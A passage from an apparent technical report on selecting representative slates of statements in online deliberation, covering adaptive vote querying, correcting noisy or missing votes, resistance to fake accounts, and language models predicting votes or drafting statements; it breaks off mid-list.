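A deliberation platform could also ask participants which statement would improve a summary, but their answers would not necessarily show which statements they approve of, and coverage depends on approval. A participant may reject a view but still choose it because the summary lacks it. That could produce a good summary, but the theorems about coverage and JR would no longer apply to it.

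### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

*A Threshold Greedy Algorithm for Noisy Submodular Maximization* (Chen, Xing and Crawford, 2023) compares each statement's marginal gain with a threshold instead of comparing statements with each other. The threshold starts near the value of the best single statement. The algorithm goes through the list and adds every statement whose gain is above the threshold, then lowers the threshold by a fixed percentage and repeats this until the slate is full or the threshold is very low.

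A routine called Confident Sample makes each decision. After every answer, it calculates an interval that very probably contains the true gain. It accepts the item once the lower end reaches the threshold minus a tolerance ε, and rejects it once the upper end falls to the threshold plus ε. If neither happens, it stops at a preset maximum number of answers and decides by the average so far.

Suppose the threshold is 10%, the tolerance is one percentage point and each decision may have a 0.1% chance of failing. A statement whose gain is very close to 10% may need the maximum of about 41,500 people. A statement with zero gain is rejected after about 940 people, because the upper end of its interval has fallen to 11% by then. If only a few of the 1,000 statements in a discussion have large gains, such early rejections could save most of the votes.

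The final score is at least (1 − 1/e − r) · OPT − 2kε, where r is the percentage by which the threshold falls each time. As in the repaired theorem for greedy selection, the error of a single decision is multiplied by k. With k = 8 and r = 10%, the method may need 44 passes through the list, compared with eight for ordinary greedy selection. For a slate this short, it saves votes only if most decisions end early.

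Chen and colleagues ran it on collections of tagged web pages and photographs, adding random noise to the exact gains. It generally used fewer samples in total than sampling to a fixed precision or the method of Singla and colleagues, but a version of Singla and colleagues' method used slightly fewer samples per decision on one of the collections. Which method needs fewer samples depends on whether the gains cluster around the threshold or around each other, and tests on photographs with artificial noise can't show which pattern is typical of opinions.

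Both methods count each estimate as if it were obtained separately, but a participant who answers a query set supplies estimates for a dozen statements at once. A platform would therefore gain little by dropping a statement from a set unless it replaced that statement with a more useful one, as the UCB method does.

With coverage, the platform can also skip some of the questions in a query set. A participant who approves any statement on the slate adds nothing to the estimated gain of other statements, so the platform can ask about the slate first and stop if the participant approves any of those statements. For example, when the platform is choosing the last statement for a slate of eight and the first seven cover 70% of participants, the average participant answers at most 11 questions instead of 20. This doesn't work for PAV, where a second or third approved statement still counts.

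### What a platform must be able to control

All these methods need control over routing, the rule that decides who sees which statements. If a platform already has a routing rule with other aims, Halpern and colleagues suggest splitting either the places in each query set or the participants between that rule and the adaptive method. The adaptive method then gets only some of the votes.

The theorems also treat each new participant as a random draw from one fixed population. In a real discussion, committed supporters may arrive on the first day and everyone else in the second week, after a news report. Later votes would then come from a different group than the one that shaped the first half of the slate. Collecting more votes doesn't correct this, and none of the bounds account for it.

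Statements submitted on the last evening are another difficulty because they can't collect enough votes to compete. Halpern and colleagues point out that a platform can set a deadline for new statements, as Polis has done, and leave time for voting afterwards. This restores the guarantee but excludes ideas that people have only after seeing what others wrote.

Halpern and colleagues also note that fixing all questions beforehand lets a platform do the calculations offline and prevents participants from influencing what others are asked. Under an adaptive method, a small group that votes early can get its own statements shown to later participants and keep rival statements from being shown for a while. Choosing participants at random would protect against this, but a website that anyone can visit doesn't do that.

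## What changes when some answers are wrong?

If participants click the wrong button, a method can choose a bad slate even when its questions are the right ones. Lindeboom and colleagues model such mistakes by flipping each recorded vote with probability p. The flips are independent, even when a participant answers the same question twice.

These errors do limited harm to the ranking of single statements. If a fraction a of participants supports a statement and each answer is flipped with probability p, the recorded approval rate averages p + (1 − 2p) · a. At p = 0.1, a true rate of 0% becomes 10%, 50% stays at 50%, and 100% becomes 90%. The more popular of two statements still has the higher rate on average, so approval voting only needs more votes to detect the smaller differences.

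Wrong answers distort coverage more, because a single false approval makes a participant look covered. If a slate has eight statements that nobody supports and p = 0.1, each participant has a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of answering all eight correctly, so the slate appears to cover 57% of participants.

| Statements on a slate of eight that a participant really approves | Chance that the participant looks covered |
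|---|---|
| 0 | 57.0% |
| 1 | 95.2% |
| 2 | 99.5% |

The errors can also reverse the ranking of two slates. Suppose 65% of participants approve exactly one statement on the first slate, 60% approve exactly two on the second, and in each case the other participants approve none. The first slate covers more participants, but in the recorded votes it covers 81.8% on average and the second covers 82.5%. Adding participants makes the wrong ranking more likely, because the recorded shares get closer to these averages.

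### Asking the same question again

Lindeboom and colleagues repair the votes before they choose a slate. They ask every participant about every statement U times and take the majority answer as the real vote. By a Chernoff bound, which limits how often many independent answers go wrong together, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most

(4p(1 − p))^(U/2)

There are n · m majority answers. If each has a failure probability of at most δ/(nm), the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ. Solving for U gives

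U ≥ 2 · ln(nm/δ) / ln(1/(4p(1 − p)))

For 1,921 participants, 197 statements, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 31.01, so the method needs 32 repeats. Using exact binomial probabilities lowers the number to 27. The formula gives 71 repeats at p = 0.2 and 182 at p = 0.3.

The whole vote table is then correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Greedy selection reaches its usual guarantee of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage, and so does the local search for slates with quotas. The total number of votes is on the order of nm log(nm/δ), and p affects only the constant factor.

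In the Uber example, that means 12.1 million votes, or 6,304 per participant. At five seconds per vote, each participant would spend almost nine hours voting.

In *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) use the same repair for a different problem, in which stakeholders accept or reject proposed mixtures of several options. Their formula requires at least 2 · ln(L/δ)/(1 − 2p)² repeats, where L is the number of different questions. It gives a larger number, 51, for the Uber example because it comes from a looser inequality. They state that p only has to be an upper limit on the error rate, so a platform that is sure that its error rate is below 10% can use 32 repeats without knowing the exact rate.

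Much of this effort goes into details that the slate doesn't depend on. Five repeats reduce the error rate from 10% to 0.9%, so eight unsupported statements appear to cover 7% of participants instead of 57%. That may be accurate enough to choose a good slate, even though about 3,200 of the 378,437 votes in the table would still be wrong.

### A lower bound for very small coverage

Lindeboom and colleagues also claim that no method can do much better. According to their theorem, any method that reaches 1 − 1/e of the best coverage with probability at least 1 − δ needs, in expectation, at least on the order of nm log(1/δ) votes.

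The proof compares two vote tables that are hard to tell apart. For example, with k = 2, two statements in the first table have four supporters each, every other statement has one, and nobody approves more than one statement. The best slate covers eight people. Replacing one of its statements reduces this to five, just below 63.2% of eight, so only the best slate is good enough. The second table adds 11 approvals, divided between two of the weak statements. Those two now cover 13 people, while the old slate still covers eight, just below 63.2% of 13. A method therefore has to detect the 11 new approvals, which could be almost anywhere in the table.

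This argument works only for k = 2. With k = 3, a slate that keeps two of the three strong statements already has more than two thirds of the best coverage, so it meets the guarantee without the third. One slate can then meet the guarantee in both tables, so the method doesn't need to tell them apart. The proof uses the inequality (k − 1)u + 1 < (1 − 1/e)ku, where u is the number of supporters of each strong statement, and no value of u satisfies it when k is 3 or more.

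For longer slates, the bound needs a different example, which is derived here. Let k = 8, and suppose each statement has one supporter of its own and everyone else approves nothing. Every slate then covers eight people. Now suppose five of the people who approved nothing all approve the same statement. The best slate covers 13 people, and any slate without that statement covers eight, or 61.5% as many. A method that guarantees 63.2% must find that statement.

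With the numbers from the Uber discussion, 1,724 people approve nothing at first. They form 344 groups of five, and each group could be the new supporters of any of the 197 statements, giving 67,768 possibilities. No two possibilities involve the same entry in the vote table. The information inequality in the published proof shows that, at p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a method must collect an average of about 1.5 votes per possibility, or 104,000 in total. For a fixed k and p, and with clearly more participants than statements, this total grows in proportion to nm.

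Wrong answers account for less than half of the votes needed. Even if every answer were correct, a method would need about 62,000 votes to find the five new supporters, because it would still have to search nearly all the possible votes. The task is hard because the best slate covers only 13 of 1,921 people (0.7%), and few organisers would care about finding a slate that covers so few.

The proof technique comes from the problem studied in *Complexity of Round-Robin Allocation with Potentially Noisy Queries* (Li, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2024). People take turns choosing their favourite remaining item, and the problem is to find how many questions it takes to work out who gets what. One mistaken preference can change the result, so a method must be right about almost everyone, whereas a slate for a deliberation can still be good when the method is wrong about many individual participants.

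### Correcting the total instead of every vote

If the best slate covers a fixed share of participants, estimating that share is enough. The platform can do this without repeating questions if it knows p. The derivation below is this report's own and doesn't come from Lindeboom and colleagues' paper.

For a recorded vote y, which is 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, define

w(y) = (1 − p − y) / (1 − 2p)

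At p = 0.1, a recorded disapproval has the value 1.125 and a recorded approval −0.125. If the participant really disapproves, the average value is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. If they really approve, it is 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.

We multiply the values of each participant's votes on all k statements of a slate. Because the errors are independent, the average of the product over possible errors equals the product of the averages, which is 1 if the participant approves none of the statements and 0 if they approve at least one. The mean of these products over many participants is therefore an unbiased estimate of the uncovered share.

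In the 100-participant example, everyone approves at least one statement when B and C are selected, but the recorded votes show an average of nine people approving neither. When A and D are selected, 40 people approve neither, but the recorded average is 33.4. The corrected estimates equal the true numbers on average. In a small sample, an estimate can still be far off and may fall below 0% or above 100%.

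The same idea gives the marginal gain of a new statement if we multiply the product for the current slate by (y − p)/(1 − 2p), where y is the vote on the new statement. The result averages 1 for participants who approve the new statement and nothing on the slate, and 0 for everyone else. Greedy selection can use these gains directly.

The price of the correction is a wider spread. For a slate of eight at p = 0.1, one participant contributes 2.57 if all eight recorded votes are disapprovals and −0.29 if one is an approval. All other possible values lie between these two. In general, the distance between the highest and lowest values is

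(1 − p)^(k − 1) / (1 − 2p)^k

and the sample that Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the square of this distance. With truthful answers the distance is 1.

| Error rate p | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 28 | 156 |
| 0.3 | 59 | 550 | 15,800 |

Each entry shows how many times as large the sample must be as it would be with truthful answers. At p = 0.1 and k = 8, the sample must be about eight times as large. Adaptive greedy selection needs this full increase only for its last step, because the earlier slates are shorter, so its total number of votes rises a little more than fourfold.

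If p, the slate size and the share of participants covered by the best slate are all fixed, the number of votes is therefore still of order m log m, regardless of the size of the population. This is compatible with the lower bound of order nm, because the best slate in the examples for that bound covers a share that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

A guarantee for greedy selection takes an impractical number of votes even when all answers are truthful, and it still does when some are wrong, but checking one slate takes far fewer. Suppose that 1,921 people vote once on each of eight statements, about 15,400 votes in total, and that 80% of them really approve exactly one. The standard error that wrong answers cause in the corrected estimate is then less than two percentage points.

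The correction can also be combined with a few repeats. Taking the majority of three answers reduces the error rate to 2.8%, which lowers the factor for k = 8 from 8.1 to 1.7. Collecting three answers per question from 1.7 times as many people takes about five times the original number of votes, which is over a third fewer than correcting single answers requires. If 20% of single answers are wrong, the combination needs over 80% fewer votes.

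### When the error rate is unknown or uneven

The correction is sensitive to the error rate p. If the true rate is 11% and the platform assumes 10%, eight statements that nobody supports appear to cover about 10% of participants. The mistake matters less when the slate actually covers most people, because it mainly distorts the contribution of uncovered participants.

In a task with checkable answers, such as whether two database entries describe the same person, a platform can measure the error rate p from a small sample. Mazumdar and Saha (2017), in *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, remark that this often works for crowd workers. Opinions can't be checked this way, but a platform could ask some people the same question twice and estimate the error rate from how often their answers differ. For example, two independent answers with an error rate of 10% disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.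 But someone who makes the same mistake twice gives matching answers, so the estimate can be low when the true error rate is high.

People also approve by mistake and disapprove by mistake at different rates. Suppose that someone who rejects a statement approves it with probability a, and someone who supports it disapproves it with probability b. The correction then becomes

w(y) = (1 − b − y) / (1 − a − b)

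which again averages 1 for real disapproval and 0 for real approval. A platform can use separate rates for each statement as well, for instance if one contains a confusing double negative, but it has to estimate them all.

Errors are harder to correct when some participants make more of them than others. Suppose that 80% of people never make a mistake and 20% click at random, so that they are wrong half the time. The average error rate is 10%, as before. Eight unsupported statements now appear to cover 20% of participants instead of 57%, because the same few people make all the errors. Applying the correction for p = 0.1 would give an uncovered share of 205%, which is worse than no correction. Repeating questions doesn't help with the random clickers either, because the majority of their answers is also random.

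Lindeboom and colleagues leave error rates that vary over time or between people for later work. Fatigue is a particular problem for their method of handling wrong answers, which repeats questions and so multiplies the number asked by 32. If fatigue raises the error rate towards one half after a few hundred answers, the later repeats carry almost no information.

### The same mistake every time

A participant who has misunderstood a statement will probably misunderstand it again. If so, asking them 32 times produces the same wrong answer each time, and taking the majority vote does not correct it.

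Mazumdar and Saha study persistent errors in clustering, where items are sorted into groups based on people's answers about whether two items belong together. Each question has one fixed answer, which is wrong with probability p. On several data sets from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, taking the majority of several workers' answers sometimes increased the number of errors. That can happen when most workers get the same question wrong.

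A clustering method can still succeed by asking different questions. It compares an item with many members of a group to decide whether the item belongs there, so some wrong answers do little harm. With g groups, Mazumdar and Saha's method needs on the order of ng log n/(1 − 2p)² questions. This works only if the groups are large enough. If an item belongs to one of two groups that each have only one other member, only two questions directly test which group is right, and either answer may be permanently wrong.

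*Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* (Chien, Pan and Milenkovic, 2018) builds on this result. Its method chooses group centres almost as good as the best possible ones despite persistent errors, if no group is too small. For allocating items in turns, Li and colleagues consider a reasonable success rate impossible under persistent errors. A single wrong comparison between someone's two favourite items can spoil the result.

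Choosing a slate by estimated coverage is more like clustering with large groups. The correction uses each vote only once, so it doesn't matter whether a participant would repeat a mistake, but errors must still be independent between people and between statements. If they are, the platform can estimate how many people are covered, though not which ones. The precision of that estimate then depends on the number of participants, and asking them more questions can't detect a slate's advantage if it is only five people out of 1,921.

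### Fake accounts and organised voting

Dishonest votes don't follow a known error rate. Someone with 200 accounts can cast the same votes from all of them and choose those votes after seeing how others have voted.

With complete votes, F fake accounts can add at most F people to any slate's apparent coverage. The best slate, which covers the most real participants, is still available, so the slate with the highest apparent coverage covers at most F fewer real participants than the best slate does.

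A fake group can still get a place on the slate. If the first seven statements cover 90% of 1,921 real participants, any further statement can cover at most 192 more real participants. Greedy selection will then give the eighth place to a statement that 193 fake accounts approve, if they approve nothing else. Approval voting would not select this statement if eight others had more than 193 approvals. Coverage is easier to exploit than approval voting here because it is designed to include minorities that have nothing on the slate yet.

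Justified representation (JR) can even require the slate to include a statement that a fake account approves. With 1,921 real participants and a slate of k = 8 statements, 275 fake accounts make up one eighth of all accounts. If they all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve something on the slate. JR depends only on the votes, so it protects fake minorities as much as real ones.

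Sparse votes make manipulation easier, because a few accounts may be the only ones that have voted on a new statement. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for systems that give each option a numerical score. It shows that neither the mean nor the median limits the influence of a single voter. If ten fake accounts are the only ones to score an option, both return the score those accounts gave it.

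Their condition, L-Lipschitz resilience, requires that removing any one voter change each option's score by at most L. F malicious voters can then change a score by at most F · L. One way to achieve this is a regularised median, which is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − s(i)|, summed over everyone who scored the option

where s(i) is the score from voter i. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each vote pulls it towards that voter's score with a fixed force. If L = 0.01 and ten accounts give an option a score of 1, the result is 0.1, and it takes 100 such accounts to reach 1. An honest new option rises just as slowly.

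Allouah and colleagues combine this median with steps that adjust for harsh and generous scoring, and call the resulting method Mehestan. They prove that it also recovers unanimous preferences from incomplete scores, under two conditions. Any two voters must have scored at least two options in common, and each of them must have given those two options different scores. In addition, each option needs more than

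(8/L) · (largest difference between true scores / smallest nonzero difference)²

voters. For four options with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2 and L = 0.1, that is 1,280 voters per option. Halving L to get more protection doubles the number.

The theorem is of limited use for a deliberation, where participants disagree. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with this kind of resilience can always recover a majority's view from sparse votes. They also score each option separately, so the limit on individual scores doesn't carry over to a slate, where a score change of less than L can decide which of two statements with almost equal scores gets the last place.

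The simulations of Mehestan used 150 voters and 300 options. Honest voters scored about 8% of the options, while malicious voters scored every option using one shared set of random scores. Setting L to 0.1 gave more accurate results than setting no limit when some voters were malicious, and only slightly less accurate results when none were. With very sparse votes, however, a simple median of rescaled scores did better than Mehestan. The simulations didn't include attackers who concentrate on a few rarely seen options, which is the danger that motivates the method.

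For yes-or-no votes, a simpler rule sets the same kind of limit. The platform divides the number of approvals by the number of accounts that saw the statement, or by 1/L if that is larger. With L = 0.01, a statement that five accounts have seen and approved scores 5% instead of 100%, and no account can change a score by more than one percentage point. The rule also works for estimated marginal gains when the votes need no correction for errors. The platform still can't tell 50 residents from one person with 50 accounts unless it checks who is behind each account.

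## What can be done with votes already collected, and can missing ones be predicted?

An organiser may start thinking about the slate only after the discussion has closed. The participants have left by then, so it is too late to ask them anything more, and the slate has to be chosen using a vote table with many missing entries.

Missing votes follow patterns because platforms show some statements more often than others. Grossi notes that Polis shows each statement with a probability that depends on its rank, so a statement that does well early gets more votes later. If people who would reject a statement are less likely to see it, its missing votes are "missing not at random", meaning that the chance that a vote is missing depends on what it would have been. The recorded votes alone can't show how large this effect is.

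A statement's age affects how many votes it gets, and from whom, even if the platform picks statements at random. Suppose the Uber discussion had opened with 20 statements and grown steadily to its final 197 while votes came in at a constant rate. An opening statement would have collected about 262 votes, one submitted halfway through about 68, and one submitted with a tenth of the time left about 11, all from latecomers.

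The few heavy voters also dominate the data on overlaps. Someone who votes on 150 statements supplies data on 11,175 pairs of statements, as much as 248 people with ten votes each. The many participants who vote only once supply no data on pairs.

### One table, several ways to fill it

Suppose 100 participants are voting on three statements, X, Y and Z, and the slate has room for two. Everyone has voted on X and Y. Z was added late, and the platform showed it to 10% of the people who approve X and 20% of those who reject X. A question mark stands for a missing vote.

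| Participants | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting every missing vote as a disapproval gives a lower bound on a slate's coverage, because the actual votes could only add supporters. Counting them all as approvals gives an upper bound, which excludes only the people who have rejected every statement on the slate.

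| Slate | Gaps as disapprovals | Gaps as approvals | Weighted by the chance of being shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| X, Z | 56 | 96 | 80 |
| Y, Z | 16 | 93 | 40 |

An organiser who uses the lower bound chooses X and Y, mainly because so few people have seen Z. Using the upper bound instead favours statements that few people have seen. A statement that nobody has seen could have everyone's support, so any slate that includes it has an upper bound of 100%.

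In a table as sparse as the one from the Uber discussion, the two bounds are too far apart to be useful. If the votes had been spread evenly, only about 36% of participants would have voted on at least one of the eight statements on a slate, and practically nobody would have voted on all eight. The lower bound would then be only about 36% even if everyone approved of all eight statements, and the upper bound would be nearly 100% even if everyone rejected them all.

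Weighting narrows the range by using the chance that each participant had of seeing a statement. The platform showed Z to one in five of the people who reject X, so each of those who voted on Z stands for five people. Six of them approve Z, which gives an estimate of 30 people who approve Z but not X. Added to the 50 supporters of X, that makes 80. The general formula for the gain from Z is

estimated gain = Σ 1/π(i), summed over participants who saw and approved Z but approve nothing on the slate

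where π(i) is the chance that the platform would show Z to participant i.

The raw approval rate for Z would have been misleading because the platform showed Z more often to people who like it. Of the 15 people who voted on Z, 40% approve it, but the weighted estimate is 30%. Grossi describes a simpler method, in which Polis fills in each missing vote with the statement's average before drawing its map of opinions. Here, every missing vote on Z would become 0.4, and X and Z would score 72. This is too low because the method gives supporters and opponents of X the same average, although all the recorded approvals of Z come from opponents of X.

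Ten people are a small sample. If six of them approve a statement, the 95% confidence interval for the true approval rate is 26% to 88%, so X and Z could cover between 63 and 94 people. The evidence still favours X and Z over X and Y, but only narrowly at the lower end of that range.

Weighting also requires the platform to have logged each participant's chance of being shown a statement when it chose what to show, and a finished vote table usually lacks this record. Every participant must also have had some chance of seeing the statement. Authors always see their own statements, so an author's approval should count once even if the platform rarely showed the statement to others. The log doesn't account for people who see a statement and leave without voting, perhaps because it annoyed them.

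For longer slates, the relevant probability is that one participant sees several statements together. If a platform independently shows each of three statements to a random 10% of participants, about one person in 1,000 sees all three, and that person's votes have to represent the other 999. Weighting can correct for uneven exposure, but it can't make up for a lack of participants who saw the same statements.

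### Slates that could win and slates that must

An organiser who doesn't know how likely each missing vote is to be an approval can still ask which conclusions hold however the missing votes are filled in. Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*, call a slate possible if it wins under at least one way of filling them in, and necessary if it wins under all of them. Ties count as wins.

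All three slates in the example are possible winners for coverage, and none is a necessary winner. X and Y win if nobody else approves Z, and X and Z win if everybody else approves it. For Y and Z to win, the 45 supporters of X who haven't seen Z must approve it, and the eight supporters of Y who haven't seen it must reject it. Y and Z then cover at least 61 people, and they beat X and Z because those eight people approve neither X nor Z.

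Counting every gap as an approval would miss this case, since X and Z would lead by 96 to 93. The best way to fill the gaps for one slate depends on its rivals, which makes possible winners hard to find. Imber and colleagues prove that testing whether a given slate is a possible coverage winner is NP-complete even for k = 2, so no polynomial-time method works for all vote tables unless P = NP.

Their proof builds a table in which many participants have voted on neither of the slate's two statements. One approval is enough to cover a participant, so each should approve exactly one of the two. These approvals also count for rival slates that pair one of the two statements with one from outside. The table has one outside statement for each set in a collection of three-person sets. If at least two people in a set approve the first statement, one rival slate wins, and if all three approve the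 second, another does. The slate can therefore win only if exactly one person in every set approves the first statement, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a known NP-complete problem.

For approval voting, it is easy to test whether a slate could win once the missing votes are filled in. The organiser counts each missing vote as an approval if the statement is on the slate and as a disapproval otherwise, then checks whether the slate wins. The paper leaves open whether there is a fast test for proportional approval voting (PAV).

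For any fixed k, testing whether a slate is a necessary winner takes polynomial time for both coverage and PAV. The test compares the slate with one rival at a time, filling in each participant's missing votes in the way that helps the rival most. The number of comparisons can still be very large, since a slate of eight from the Uber discussion has trillions of rivals. With as many votes missing as in that discussion, a necessary winner would hardly ever exist.

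Justified representation (JR) is much easier to check, even when k is large, because the organiser has to test only one way of filling the gaps. To test whether a slate satisfies JR in every case, the organiser counts gaps as disapprovals for statements on the slate and as approvals for all others. With k = 2, JR protects groups of 50 in the example. 40 people approve neither X nor Y, and at most 44 approve neither X nor Z, so both slates satisfy JR whatever the missing votes are. Y and Z may not, because the 50 supporters of X might approve neither.

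This test would also fail for the Uber discussion. If votes were spread evenly, at least 1,230 participants would have no recorded approval of any statement on a slate of eight. An average statement would have at most 103 recorded disapprovals, so more than 1,100 of those participants could approve the same statement outside the slate, and 241 are enough for a violation.

Extra knowledge about the participants rules out some ways of filling the gaps. *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) assumes that preferences depend on positions in a space and that voters' positions are only partly known. With at most two dimensions, necessary winners are again quick to test for a fixed k. Imber and colleagues study the case in which each participant's unseen statements have a known order, and a participant who approves one also approves all those above it. Possible coverage winners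 then become easy to test, because approving statements down to the first one on the slate covers a participant with the fewest added approvals. The same test for approval voting, which was easy without the order, becomes NP-complete. A platform rarely knows such an order, but a model that predicts votes can supply one by ranking each person's unseen statements by how likely the person is to approve them.

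### Predicting votes from other votes

Matrix factorization is a standard way to make such predictions. It gives every participant a short list of numbers f(i) and every statement a list h(j) of the same length, and predicts a vote by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A computer chooses the numbers that make

Σ (v(i, j) − f(i) · h(j))² + λ · (sum of the squares of all the numbers)

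as small as possible, where the first sum runs only over recorded votes. The second term keeps the numbers small, so that the model doesn't explain every accidental vote, and the constant λ sets how strongly it does so.

With two numbers per list, the Uber discussion would need 4,236 numbers, far fewer than the votes it collected, so prediction is possible if opinions follow a few broad patterns. The method has little data on a participant with one vote, and none on a statement without votes. A view that doesn't fit the broad patterns tends to disappear, since the model can reduce its total error more by fitting common views.

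Coverage also depends on how the organiser uses the predictions. Suppose a model learns from the example that 75% of the people who reject both X and Y approve Z, and that nobody else does. Using these percentages directly gives X and Z a coverage of 50 + 6 + 24 = 80, where 24 is 75% of the 32 people in the large group without a vote on Z. If the organiser instead rounds each prediction to a yes or a no, all 32 count as supporters, and coverage rises to 88. If the rate were 25%, rounding would count none of them as supporters.

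Two models can make the same predictions for every statement and still imply very different coverage. Suppose both give someone a 20% chance of approving each of eight statements. If these chances are independent, the person has an 83% chance of approving at least one. If the statements are near-duplicates, that chance may be only 20%.

Overall accuracy isn't enough to tell which model is better either. Suppose ten out of 100 people approve a statement. One model predicts that nobody approves it. Another identifies all ten supporters but wrongly adds ten more, doubling the true level of support. Both models are right about 90 people, so they have the same accuracy.

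*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) examines this problem with data from four consultations, which had over 90,000 participants and a million votes in 22 languages, or about 11 votes per person. The study compares models by how often they predict individual votes correctly and by how well their predictions preserve the overall pattern of opinion. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved that pattern. According to the paper, predicted votes can amplify, suppress or reorder support for statements. A platform that reports only its model's accuracy therefore leaves out whether the predictions distorted support in these ways, which readers of the slate need to know.

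The organiser can use predictions without relying on their accuracy by making what survey statisticians call a difference estimate. The organiser adds up the predicted votes, then corrects the total using the errors among people whose votes are known. In the example, the rounded predictions give Z 40 supporters among the people who reject X. Eight of those 40 have voted on Z and only six approve it, so the model overcounts by two among voters who each stand for five people. Subtracting ten gives 30, the same estimate as weighting alone. If the model is good, the correction is small and the estimate is more precise than plain weighting. A bad model makes the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average as long as the chances of being shown the statement are correct.

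Grossi objects on democratic grounds that filling in votes credits participants with attitudes they never agreed to. The objection applies most clearly when a platform treats predicted votes as if people had cast them. An estimate that 30 out of 50 people would approve statement Z doesn't assign a vote to any particular person. It still lets people who never saw Z affect the slate, but every survey based on a sample does something similar.

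### Predicting votes from words

A language model can also use what participants have written, and can predict how they would rate a new statement before anyone has voted on it. Fish and colleagues tested this in August 2024 with a survey of 100 US residents on abortion. Participants answered four open questions and summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated, from 0 to 6, how well each of five example statements captured their view, and explained their ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o received all of a person's answers except the rating and explanation for one example statement, and predicted the missing rating. Repeating this for every person and statement gave 500 predictions.

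The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did almost as well, at 83.3%, when both ratings were for the same statement, so it was predicting more than which statements were popular. But the model had much more information about each participant than a typical platform collects. The median participant spent 26 minutes on the survey, and everyone wrote at least 124 words, while the average participant in the Uber discussion cast about ten votes.

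Vote prediction can also be tested on politicians, because their votes are public. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to predict votes in the European Parliament.

| Method | Share of votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.2% |
| Usual vote of the member's political group | 65.3% |
| The language model Mistral Large, not told the member's gender | 75.4% |
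| Majority of the member's group on the same question | 88.3% |

The study's more detailed scores imply that the rule based on a group's usual vote recognised about 97% of votes in favour but only a third of votes against. The language model recognised about 80% and 70%, so it was much better at finding opposition that went against a group's usual vote. It still predicted votes much less well than a method that used colleagues' votes on the same question, which is the kind of information that real votes on a statement provide.

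These averages are weak evidence about people with rare views. If a model is right 95% of the time for 90% of participants and 40% of the time for the other 10%, its overall accuracy is still almost 90%. Fish and colleagues say that researchers must study and counteract bias against groups and viewpoints before anyone uses such a system for important decisions.

A language model's predictions may also change with its instructions. In a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) gave GPT-4o two different sets of instructions for predicting the same people's ratings. The two sets of predictions had a relatively low correlation, so at least one set must have been inaccurate.

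### Letting a model write the slate

In both papers, the model also writes the statements, so they don't have to be chosen from those that participants submitted. Fish and colleagues separate two tasks. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how a given participant would rate a given statement. In a generative query, it receives a group of participants and a number r, and has to write the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

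For a slate of k statements, r = n/k. The process queries for the best statement for all participants, adds it to the slate and assigns it to the r people who rate it highest. It then sets those people aside and repeats these steps with the rest until everyone has a statement.

If the answers to both kinds of query are perfect, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR). Suppose it didn't. Then some group of at least n/k people would all rate one statement θ or higher but rate their assigned statements below θ. When the process first set aside a member of this group, the whole group was still there, so a statement existed that n/k people rated θ or higher. The process must have chosen a statement rated at least as highly, so everyone assigned to it, including that member, rated it θ or higher. This contradicts the assumption that every member rated their assigned statement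 below θ. The argument covers every statement that anyone could have written, so the guarantee holds even for statements nobody proposed.

A generative query needs information about everyone in the group, but a language model can process only a limited amount of text. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query can include at most an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with n/k. For n = 10,000 participants and k = 5 statements, their bound is about 10⁷². The proof relies on contrived votes, with a separate popular statement for practically every small group. When opinions have more structure, a random sample of participants is enough. Its size doesn't depend on n but grows with k⁴, which is 625 for five statements.

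The researchers used the abortion survey to produce a slate of five statements. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights, one was clearly against, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well".

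A much simpler method did almost as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked for five statements in a single request, 78 people gave theirs one of the top two ratings, and three rated theirs below "well". The more elaborate process has a slightly clearer advantage when the two slates are compared for possible violations of BJR. The largest group with a shared complaint about its slate had five members, who all rated a statement in favour of banning abortion in every case as "exceptional", while the largest such group for the simple slate had nine. Both groups are well below the 20 members that BJR requires, but the researchers could check each slate only against the five statements on the other. The guarantee does not cover a group as small as the five people with the strictest view, so they have no claim to one of the five places.

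*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls generative social choice the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. That claim is too strong if it covers methods that select from existing statements, because Halpern and colleagues' adaptive method also has such a guarantee. Fish and colleagues' proof for generative social choice also assumes perfect answers from the language model, which no model gives.

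Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia therefore work out what remains of the guarantee when the answers contain errors. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a larger group can have a longer statement. Their result depends on four quantities:

- Every predicted rating is within β points of the real one.
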